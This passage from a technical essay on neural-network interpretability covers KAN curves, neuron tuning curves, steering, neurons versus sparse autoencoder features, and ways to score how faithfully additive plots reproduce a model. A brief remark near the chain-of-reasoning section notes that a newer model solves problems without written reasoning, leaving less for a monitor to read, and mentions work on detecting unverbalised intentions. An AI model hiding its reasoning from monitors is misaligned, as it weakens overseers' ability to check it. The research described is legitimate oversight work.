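$$\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \tfrac1n\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and the points (3, 4) and (7, 1). Both have the weighted sum 5, but after normalization the first gives 1.41 and the second 1.00. The neuron's response depends on the length of the whole input as well as on its direction w. (An ungated neuron is still a ridge function of the normalized input.)

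Analysts often hold these factors fixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes slopes by treating the denominator in the formula above, the sigmoid factor inside SiLU, and the attention weights as constants at their values for the current input. This gives a simple linear account of that input, but the constants and the resulting account change for other inputs.

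### Networks with a curve on every connection

Instead of using one fixed activation function, a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN) learns a separate curve for every connection. In the design that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced, node j adds up one curve per input,

$$z_j = \sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i)$$

and passes the total to the next layer, whose connections have curves of their own. The curves are splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly on a grid.

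If all the first-layer curves are straight lines, each z is a weighted sum and a two-layer KAN is an additive index model. Letting them bend allows the network to represent more with fewer curves. For the ratio x/y, which no finite sum of ridge functions equals, a KAN needs only three curves if the inputs are positive:

$$\frac{x}{y} = \exp(\log x - \log y)$$

Liu and colleagues trained a network with five hidden nodes on examples of division. Pruning left one hidden node, with two logarithmic curves leading into it and an exponential curve leading out. A reader can check the plot by hand. For 6/2, the logarithmic curves give 1.79 and −0.69, the node adds them to get 1.10, and the exponential curve turns this into 3.

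Similarly, a network trained on multiplication kept two nodes and used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). This split differs from the two parabolas in the xNN's plot, although the function is the same.

Another test used the rule for adding velocities in special relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. The researchers' own construction took five layers, but training found a network with two. In hindsight they connected this to a trick that physicists know:

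$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$$

The quantity artanh u is called the rapidity, and rapidities add. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from such a network. That may be optimistic, because the formula needs only one hidden node and the pruned network had two, so its plot probably didn't show rapidities cleanly.

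They also fitted KANs to simulations of electrons in disordered materials, where a boundary separates electron waves that spread out from waves that stay trapped. For one model of this kind, the theoretical boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The network's formula had seven terms and classified 99.0% of cases correctly. After rescaling, it is

$$0.93\,\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2.41 + 0.07E^2 + 0.16\alpha^2 + 0.03E + 0.04\alpha = 0$$

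The answer is recognizable in the first three terms, but someone who didn't already know it would have to guess which terms to drop. On the knot data, KANs rediscovered several known relationships but, as Liu and colleagues say, found nothing new.

The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that a two-layer network of this kind with 2n + 1 hidden nodes can exactly represent any continuous function of n inputs on a cube. For ten inputs that is 231 curves, far fewer than the thousands of ridge functions that a smooth function of ten inputs can require. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves will be readable, because they may be fractal. *KANs need curvature* (2026) notes that the first-layer curves are generically non-smooth even when the target function is smooth, and recommends penalizing curvature during training.

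### Objections to reading KAN plots

A KAN's curves are not unique either. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) considers a single hidden node with one outgoing curve. Doubling all the incoming curves and stretching the outgoing curve horizontally by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, even if every curve is centered at zero. Fixing the scale as well makes the curves unique up to sign, but only under further conditions.

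One such condition is that the node has more than one input. If only one active connection leads into a node, the network can apply any invertible curve there and undo it in the next layer. For example, a reader might try to interpret an exponential and the logarithm that follows it, although the two cancel out. Two hidden nodes are also ambiguous if their outgoing curves are straight lines, because training can move part of a curve from one node to the other.

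*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) points out that scientists who convert the curves into formulas will get different candidate laws from the same data if the result changes with the random seed.

In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Mysore (2026) argues that a curve deep inside a KAN isn't an explanation, even if it is stable. Its horizontal axis is an internal quantity, and the plot doesn't show which inputs drive that quantity, whether later layers use the curve's output, or whether the prediction would change without it. Mysore therefore tests curves in a forecasting model by removing them. The model adds a KAN correction to a linear forecast, and each connection in the KAN has a fixed SiLU part plus a learned spline. Removing only the splines isolates the effect of the learned shapes. On weather data, this did up to 41% as much damage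 as removing the connections entirely, so the learned shapes mattered, but more than half of the damage came from losing the fixed SiLU parts.

The KAN was not clearly more accurate than the alternatives in these tests. A version that used an ordinary network for the correction performed about as well on eight data sets. Mysore concludes that the KAN's value lies in its interpretability.

Size is a bigger obstacle in language models. Alves and Vicente trained a small one with six layers and about 10 million parameters. Its KAN layers, which replaced the usual neurons, contained 884,736 curves. Looking at one per second would take ten days nonstop, so they analyzed the curves by computer. Of the 50 most active curves in each layer, up to 97% closely matched one of six simple formulas, such as a cubic or a sigmoid.

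This result came mostly from the coarse spline grid, so it is less encouraging for interpretability than it sounds. On that grid, every curve is a mixture of the same six functions, and 63% of the curves matched a simple formula even in an untrained network. With a grid of 5 intervals instead of 2, the share in trained networks fell from 97% to 18.7%, and with 10 intervals it fell to 13.3%. The finer grids made the curves harder to summarize, and the prediction error was similar or somewhat worse.

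The readable version was also somewhat less accurate. On a test of English grammar where guessing scores 50%, models with spline KANs scored about 59% and models with ordinary neurons about 63%. Some other KAN-like designs matched the ordinary models.

### Plotting a neuron against something meaningful

A plot is easier to read if its horizontal axis is a quantity people already understand. Neuroscientists have long plotted a cell's firing rate against quantities such as the angle of a bar of light, calling the result a *tuning curve*.

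The best-known tuning curves in artificial networks come from *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curved edges. They rotated images of curves through a full circle and recorded each neuron's activation. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the ten covered the circle. The researchers also drew artificial curves to check that the neurons weren't responding to something else in the photographs. In a 2021 follow-up, they set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, based on their account of how the originals worked, and got similar responses. This is much stronger evidence than the tuning curves alone because it tests the proposed mechanism.

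A neuron's tuning curve differs from its curve g because it also includes everything that earlier layers do to the stimulus. For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network represented each number a by the sines and cosines of ωa for five main frequencies ω. Most of its 512 hidden neurons responded mainly to one frequency, so their activations rose and fell periodically as a increased.

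Consider a simplified neuron of this kind:

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(\omega a)+\cos(\omega b)\big)$$

The neuron's own curve is a hinge, which isn't periodic, so the waves come from the layer before it. The shape of the tuning curve against a also depends on the other number, b. When cos(ωb) is 1, the plot shows a complete wave. When cos(ωb) is 0, the lower half of the wave is missing, and when cos(ωb) is −1, the plot is flat at zero. An analyst who fixed b at a value where cos(ωb) is −1 would conclude that a has no effect. The flat conditional-effect plots for a product can mislead in the same way.

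The waves suggested that the network combines the sines and cosines of a and b into those of a + b, then favors the answer that agrees at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing frequencies from the trained network. Removing the main ones ruined its answers, while removing the rest did no harm. These interventions and the weights established the algorithm, which the periodic plots had only suggested.

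### Moving activations along one direction

Another kind of curve shows how a model's output changes under *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a fixed vector v to the model's activations. If h is the original activation and f is the rest of the model, the curve is f(h + αv) plotted against the strength α.

Any function produces a curve along any line, so a smooth steering curve doesn't mean that f is a ridge function. Comparing several contexts is a better test. For a ridge function g(w·h), steering gives g(w·h + αw·v), so the plots from different contexts should be pieces of the same curve, shifted sideways. If sideways shifts can't line them up, the effect of v depends on something in the context other than w·h.

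Normalization also bends these curves. Suppose h has length 50 and v is a unit vector at right angles to it. After normalization, the share of the stream's length that lies along v is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2500+\alpha^2}}$$

The normalized component along v is 0.20 at α = 10, 0.71 at α = 50 and 0.97 at α = 200, so the response levels off even if the next layer reads v linearly. The rest of the stream shrinks to 71% of its former size at α = 50 and 24% at α = 200. Strange behavior at high strengths may therefore come from losing context rather than from an excess of the concept v represents.

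In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find one vector that made a model write negative text at one strength and perform a different, unrelated task at each of three other strengths. The hypothesis says that models represent concepts as directions. This vector contradicts a common reading of it, that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one behavior, but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

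Ridge functions with bent curves can do both of these things. One direction v can serve four tasks if each task has its own curve along v and the curves peak at different strengths. For the sum, suppose the third task has a hinge max(0, w·h − 1.5) and each vector raises w·h from 0 to 1. Either vector alone leaves the hinge at zero, but together they raise w·h to 2 and the hinge to 0.5. The results are therefore compatible with descriptions in terms of curves, but they show that naming the direction is not enough and that the curve has to be measured over the whole range of interest.

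Hewitt's experiment shows only that vectors with these odd properties exist. Hewitt searched for them, and the vectors a model uses in normal operation may behave better. Hewitt replies to this objection that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than the usual alternatives. That is a fair point about steering, but Hewitt also accepts that some directions may act linearly.

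### Are neurons good units?

All of this assumes that an individual neuron is worth studying, but for several years most researchers thought it wasn't. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation for these mixed responses was superposition.

The main alternative is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A typical SAE feature is

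$$\max\big(0,\ w\cdot(x-b)+c\big)$$

An SAE feature is a ridge function with a hinge for its curve, like a simple neuron. Choosing between neurons and SAE features therefore means choosing between directions, and the curve is uninformative in a plot of either. In 2024 Anthropic extracted features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet for famous people, countries and cities, and type signatures in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and the features could also cause the corresponding behavior. These results are the best argument for SAEs, because such abstract concepts had been hard to find in single neurons.

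In January 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged the idea that neurons are too tangled to use. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored every neuron by its activation times a slope and selected the highest-scoring ones. With about 200 neurons selected, the model's preference for the right verb form stayed almost fully intact when they replaced all other activations with their averages, and almost disappeared when they replaced only the selected neurons' activations. SAE features did no better for the same number of units.

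Earlier studies made neurons look worse partly because they measured a layer's output after it had mixed the neurons together. Measuring activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align concepts with neurons. The activation function is a fixed curve, so plotting it is uninformative, but it may be what distinguishes a neuron's direction from other directions. Arora and colleagues add that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so, like any surrogate, SAEs leave part of the original model unexplained.

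Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

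Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the network that contains the curve detectors, with architectural changes that became common later. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made the original neurons hard to interpret. The 90% figure for language models is less certain because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges.

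A neuron that responds to several things may still have the same effect each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it look arbitrary, but it helps produce the same name each time. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model.

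They translated output vectors into words with the *J-lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens averages the model's derivatives over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer. Opposite effects in different contexts can cancel in the average, as they can for a product. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions also corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations before averaging and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The 1% figure may therefore leave out some meanings that depend on context.

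### How many neurons a reader would need

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether weak activations can be ignored. The test used a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The strong activations were also easier to describe. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

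Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The useful part of a neuron's plot is therefore mostly at its two ends, but a tuning curve averaged over ordinary text would mainly show the range in between.

But 8% of a very large number is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per word to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with model size in all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models in the study.

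This is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit of Arora and colleagues, which explains only the choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. The 286,000 neurons support a complete prediction of the next word in any text. A person can hope to examine the neurons behind one narrow decision, but not those behind everything the model computes at a single word.

Even if neurons are good units, superposition may exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where many features have to share a few thousand dimensions, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If so, neurons read their inputs from overlapping directions, and a neuron with one clear function could still respond slightly to many unrelated features. That would fit the finding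 that weak activations are messy and matter little.

### Features that need several dimensions

Neurons and SAE features each have one direction, but some quantities take up several. Suppose a model represents the twelve months and one of its neurons must respond only to April. If the model stores the months as the numbers 1 to 12 along one line, a hinge can fire for every month after March or every month before May, but not for April alone. If it stores them as points on a unit circle, 30 degrees apart, the weighted sum in April's direction is 1 for April, 0.87 for March and May, and lower for the rest. A hinge that starts at 0.9 responds only to April. The neuron is still a ridge function with a hinge, but its tuning curve across the months has a peak at April.

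A circle becomes too crowded when it has to hold many values. With 150 values, neighbors would be only 2.4 degrees apart, and the weighted sum would drop by just 0.0009 from one to the next. More dimensions help because they let the path bend more sharply. With waves of one, two and three cycles, which take six dimensions, this drop is over four times as large for vectors of the same length.

Anthropic found something like this in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) examines how the model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line and compare the count with the length of earlier lines. It represents the count as a position on a curved path in about six dimensions. Individual SAE features cover stretches of this path, so their tuning curves are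 overlapping bumps. Attention rotates the path relative to a similar one for the line width, which lets the model estimate the remaining space.

The ten or so bump-shaped plots are all correct, but a reader who studied them one at a time could easily miss that together they describe one ordered quantity. None of them shows the rotation. A plot of the whole path is better, but making it requires knowing or guessing that the relevant quantity is the character count.

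Curved paths also appear in tasks other than predicting line breaks. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* repeats an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a list of random numbers and estimates the distribution that produced them. Changing one parameter of the distribution moves the model's activations along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve produces activations that don't correspond to any value of the parameter.

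Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic's interpretability team argued in a 2024 note that multidimensional features would require little change to most work in the field as long as representations still add and scale linearly, but that researchers would have to start again if they didn't. Hewitt's experiments test this assumption. Even if it holds, multidimensional features are a problem for a plot with one curve, because a curve beside a bar chart is not a natural way to picture a six-dimensional feature.

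### Steps in a chain of reasoning

A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might first work out "Texas" internally and then "Austin", or it might have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Both methods give the same output, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the final answer.

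A single curve can be useful here if it connects two steps. An analyst could plot the score for "Austin" against the activity of the "Texas" neurons. A rising curve would show that the second step depends on the first, at least for this question. A more specific test is to replace the activity for Texas with the activity for another state and see whether the model names that state's capital. If it does, the result is hard to explain by a memorized direct link alone.

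A flat curve is harder to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, because it recalls facts through several paths. Suppose two paths produce activities a and b, and the answer depends on max(a, b). If both are 1, lowering either one alone to 0 changes nothing, so each path has a flat curve even though the model relies on the pair. The neurons on these paths generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst can find them by reading what they contribute, but has to change them together to see what they do.

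Curves measured for separate steps also don't explain the whole chain, even when taken together. Each curve describes a neuron's response with the rest of the model held at its state for a particular input. A different input can open different gates and direct attention to different words, so the same neuron can feed a different calculation. When a model reasons at length, it also writes out intermediate results and reads them back in. One neuron's curve then covers a single step at a single word, while the chain includes hundreds or thousands of such steps.

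Some researchers have responded by studying larger units. Gurnee and colleagues find that language models have a limited set of internal representations that they can report and use flexibly in reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term focus on decomposing models completely into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety soon, such as detecting intentions that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

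## How much the curves account for and what readers take from them

An xNN's curves add up exactly to its output. Most other plots, whether they come from a surrogate, from gradients or from changing one input at a time, leave out part of the model's output, and the amount is easy to measure.

### Rebuilding the predictions

The basic check uses the curves as a model in their own right:

1. Draw the curves using one set of data.
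2. For each case in a second set, read off the height of every curve and add these heights to the model's average output.
3. Compare the sums with the model's own outputs.

The usual score is the share of variance that the sums reproduce:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between the sums and the outputs}}{\text{variance of the outputs}}$$

A score of 1 means the curves reproduce the model perfectly. Always guessing the model's average output would score 0, and a negative score means the curves do worse than that.

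Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ from independent standard normal inputs. A common way to draw a curve for x₁ is *partial dependence*, which fixes x₁ at each value in turn and averages the output over the values of x₂ in the data. Since x₂ averages zero, the curve for x₁ is the straight line x₁. Likewise, the curve for x₂ is the straight line x₂, so the prediction rebuilt by adding the curves is x₁ + x₂.

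The model's three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the two lines account for two thirds of the output's variance. At the point (2, 2), the model's output is 8 and the lines add up to 4. At (2, −2), the output is −4 and the lines add up to 0.

### The additive share of a model

No other pair of one-input curves would do better here. Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer set out the reason in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). Let f₊ be the sum of the partial dependence curves and the average output, and let r be what is left of the model after subtracting f₊. If the inputs are independent, r averages zero at every value of every single input. It is therefore uncorrelated with any function of one input, and for every additive function a,

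$$E\big[(f-a)^2\big] = E\big[r^2\big] + E\big[(f_+-a)^2\big]$$

The choice of a affects only the last term, which is zero when a is f₊.

The model's *additive share* is the share of variance that f₊ reproduces. It depends on the model and on the distribution of the inputs. In the example, halving the spread of both inputs would raise the additive share from 67% to 89%, because the product shrinks faster than the other terms. When the inputs are independent, a low score from partial dependence curves means that the model has strong interactions, which no set of one-input curves could show.

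### When the inputs are related

If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the partial dependence curves are still the straight lines x₁ and x₂, which reproduce 71% of the variance. But the curves x₁ + 0.4x₁² and x₂ + 0.4x₂² (minus a constant) reproduce 89%. They do better because the inputs now tend to have the same sign, so a large x₁² usually comes with a large positive product.

The new curve scores better, but it bends only because x₂ changes along with x₁. When x₂ is fixed, the model's response to x₁ is a straight line. The new curve is therefore a better guide to the model's typical prediction at a given x₁, but a worse guide to how the model's prediction changes when only x₁ changes.

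Partial dependence can also fail completely. Suppose the model is (x₁ − x₂)² and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The two inputs are nearly equal in most cases, so the output is usually close to zero. But partial dependence draws the curve for x₁ by evaluating the model at pairs such as (2, −2), where the output is 16. Both curves are therefore large parabolas, and their score is about −90. A single curve along x₁ − x₂ would reproduce this model exactly.

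Selbæk and Hammer propose an easily computed warning sign for such problems. After drawing the curves, the analyst multiplies each one by a factor chosen to best fit the model's outputs. If the inputs are independent, the theorem implies that every factor should be 1 and that the score shouldn't improve. In simulations with eight independent inputs, the score changed by at most 0.4% for three of four types of model. For random forests, it fell slightly. At a correlation of 0.85, the gain ranged from 4% for random forests to 59% for neural networks.

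A large gain is good evidence that related inputs have distorted the curves, if nothing else has changed their scale. We can conclude little from the absence of a gain, because in the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best factors are still exactly 1 even though the curves fall well short of the best additive ones.

The curves performed worst for neural networks in these simulations. At a correlation of 0.85, the unadjusted curves reproduced 54% of a network's variance, compared with about 90% for the two types of tree model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that networks return extreme values for combinations of inputs absent from the training data, while trees can return only values learned from the data.

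### Results on real data

The main experiment compared four methods on 13 real datasets, with four types of model for each. Besides partial dependence, the methods were:

- *Accumulated local effects*, which adds up the small changes in output within narrow ranges of an input, so that it stays close to real cases.
- *SHAP*, which divides each prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory.
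- *LIME*, which fits a simple linear model around each case.

SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged these numbers over ranges of each input to make curves. The table gives the average share of the model's variance that each set of curves reproduced on new data. For the last column, they randomly reassigned each curve's heights to different input values.

| Method | Curves as drawn | Curves rescaled to fit | Heights shuffled |
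|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The shuffled curves score far below zero, so the check responds to the curves' shapes. LIME's curves have much better shapes than their first score suggests, but they are too flat.

Some of SHAP's higher score on real data may come from curves that include the effects of related inputs. SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, but partial dependence scored higher on all five simulated designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. The example with a correlation of 0.5 shows how related inputs can raise SHAP's score. Averaging the SHAP values at each value of x₁ gives the curve x₁ + 0.25x₁² (minus a constant), which has part of the bend of the best additive curve,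 and the two SHAP curves reproduce 87% of the variance.

The averages also hide the worst failures. Selbæk and Hammer removed one real dataset because partial dependence did so badly on one of its models that the result dominated every average. They acknowledge that this was the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. For someone deciding whether to trust a particular plot, the score for the plotted model matters more than the average, and it takes only a few lines of code to compute.

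Curves that fail to capture much of a model's behavior can still predict real outcomes well. On the classification tasks, the average AUC was 0.917 for the models, 0.895 for the SHAP curves, and 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. An analyst who checked the curves only against outcomes could easily conclude that they described the model almost completely.

### Quality scores that prefer damaged curves

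Researchers have proposed many other scores for explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them by damaging explanations, either adding increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffling the heights. They counted how often each score rated the original above the damaged version, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Score | Right on average | Right when heights were shuffled |
|---|---|---|
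| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

Infidelity compares the change in a model's output that an explanation predicts with the actual change when the inputs are slightly disturbed. Selbæk and Hammer think it depends mostly on the size of the effects, which shuffling doesn't change.

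An explanation gets better sparseness and complexity scores when it concentrates on a few inputs. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some inputs at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated, so the damaged version usually scored better. Neither score was meant to measure accuracy, but toolkits often report them next to scores that were. Likewise, the penalties that make an xNN's plot sparse don't necessarily make it accurate.

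The test may favor scores computed from curves, because the researchers damaged the curves directly. Even so, a measure of faithfulness is hard to defend if it gives a shuffled curve a better score than the original.

### Scoring curves along mixed directions

All of these tests used curves of raw inputs. Curves along mixed directions can go through the same check, with a weighted sum on each horizontal axis. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, the results are quite different:

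| Plot | Share of variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| Two curves, for x₁ and x₂ | 67% |
| One curve, along x₁ + x₂ | 83% |
| Two curves, along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 100% |

One mixed curve beats two separate ones because it captures both linear terms and half of the product's variance.

However, the theorem for independent inputs does not cover every case, because weighted sums of independent inputs can be correlated. Suppose the model is x₁, and an analyst draws one curve along x₁ and another along x₁ + x₂ by averaging the output at each value. The first curve is x₁ and the second is (x₁ + x₂)/2. Their sum, 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, accounts for only half of the variance, although the first curve alone accounts for all of it. The analyst therefore has to fit the curves jointly, as backfitting does. Averaging works if the directions are at right angles and the inputs are independent standard normals,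 because the weighted sums are then independent too.

With independent inputs, the score of one-input curves cannot exceed the additive share. Ridge functions along mixed directions don't have this limit, because enough of them can approximate any continuous function, so their score means little without the number of curves. Computing the score on new data is also even more important here, since the analyst chooses the directions to suit the model.

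### Measuring how additive a network is

Rebuilding predictions tests a particular set of curves. The *quadrilateral loss*, which Di Cecco introduced in the 2026 paper that compared four ways of fitting additive models, measures interactions in a network directly, without drawing any curves. It takes two cases from the data and swaps the value of one input between them, which gives four points. For a model with two inputs, the calculation is

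$$Q = f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b')$$

where (a, b) and (a′, b′) are the two original cases. If the model is additive, every term cancels and Q is zero. If Q is zero for every possible pair of points and every input, the model must be additive.

For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the linear terms cancel and Q is (a − a′)(b − b′). With independent standard normal inputs, the average of Q² is 4. For any function of independent inputs, a quarter of this average equals the variance of the interactions that involve the swapped input. Here that variance is 1, which is the one-third of the total variance that the one-input curves missed.

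Because Q compares points some distance apart, it also works for networks of hinges, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. It needs only four evaluations of the network, so Di Cecco adds the average of Q², multiplied by a strength λ, to the training objective. A larger λ pushes the network toward an additive function.

On the California Housing data, a small penalty removed 91% of the interaction by this measure and raised the test error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interaction the network had learned was evidently unnecessary for predicting prices. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.423. On a small wine-quality dataset, a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454 and helped in all ten training runs.

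This result makes it risky to assume that every interaction in a trained network reflects the data. An interaction's size also poorly indicates whether the network needs it. Di Cecco tracked each input's interaction during 20 training runs on four datasets. The correlation between an interaction's size before the penalty took effect and its size at the end averaged only 0.25. In one run on the housing data, the penalty shrank the large interactions of latitude and longitude more than 1,300-fold, but shrank the interaction of average occupancy, the smallest at the start, only sixfold.

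Interactions also determine whether a conditional-effect plot is meaningful, because the curve's shape can depend on the values chosen for the other inputs. Di Cecco found that the curves for income and house age barely changed as the penalty grew stronger, but the curves for latitude and longitude kept changing until the network was nearly additive. He suggests drawing several curves for each input, with the other inputs held at different values. If the curves have the same shape, one is enough.

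The measure has two weaknesses for judging plots of ridge functions. First, two of the four points in each calculation are artificial, and combining San Diego's latitude with San Francisco's longitude, for instance, gives a point in the Pacific Ocean. When inputs are related, Q may mainly reflect what the network does where it has no data. Second, Q counts any mixing of inputs as interaction, even when one curve could show it, so (x₁ + x₂)² has a large Q although its plot has a single row. Swapping the values of perpendicular weighted sums instead of raw inputs would fix the second weakness, because Q would then be zero for any sum of ridge functions in those directions.

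### Splitting a network's output by input

Another 2026 method draws curves from an ordinary trained network without retraining it. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, take advantage of the fact that a network's last layer only computes a weighted sum. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. Feed the network the real values of that input with all the others set to zero, and record the activations in the last hidden layer. These activations are functions of that input alone.
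2. Do the reverse, with that input at zero and the others at their real values.
3. Use linear regression to remove from the network's predictions, and from the activations in step 1, everything that the activations in step 2 can account for.
4. Fit what remains of the predictions with what remains of the activations. Applying the fitted weights to the original activations from step 1 gives the input's curve.

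The regression in step 3 is meant to keep the same effect from being counted twice when two inputs are related. Whatever the curves don't reproduce goes into a remainder for interactions.

To test it, Caicedo and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples of

$$y = |x_1| + x_2^3 + e^{x_3} + \sin(2x_4) + \text{noise}$$

with an irrelevant fifth input. They measured how well each method recovered the true curves, and also how well the contributions added up to the network's output:

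| Method | Match with the true curves (R²) | Match with the network's output (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| NObSP | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.922 | 1.000 |

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients both divide each prediction into parts that always add up to the whole. Integrated Gradients does this by adding up slopes on the way from an average case to the actual one. Both methods are therefore guaranteed a perfect score in the last column, even if they give inputs the wrong shares. NObSP reproduced less of the output but recovered the curves better. Selbæk and Hammer avoid the guaranteed score by turning the numbers for single cases into fixed curves and then testing how well those curves predict new cases.

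The test favors NObSP because the true function is additive. For real data the true curves are unknown, so Caicedo and colleagues instead checked whether the inputs with the largest contributions also changed the prediction most when reset to a baseline. Integrated Gradients did best or tied for best on all nine datasets. On California Housing, for example, its correlation was 0.991, compared with 0.934 for KernelSHAP and 0.878 for NObSP. This measure ranks inputs without assessing the shapes of the curves, so the result doesn't contradict the first one, but NObSP's main advantage remains untested on real data.

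Caicedo and colleagues also argue that NObSP avoids the unrealistic combinations of inputs that partial dependence relies on. That claim seems too strong, since step 1 feeds the network cases that are exactly average in every input but one. They report that the size of the interaction remainder was hard to interpret, so the quadrilateral measure is better for judging how additive a network is.

### Curves where there are no data

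A plot can reproduce almost all of a model's variance and still mislead, because the score is an average over the available cases. If a curve is right for 99% of cases and wrong by a full standard deviation of the output for the other 1%, the score falls by only 0.01, but that 1% may cover half of the plot's horizontal axis.

This is common with skewed inputs. In the housing data, average rooms, bedrooms and occupancy per household all have long tails, which is where the four fitting methods Di Cecco compared gave different results. Di Cecco's unpenalized network also showed apparent structure in these tails, but that structure flattened when the penalty removed interactions.

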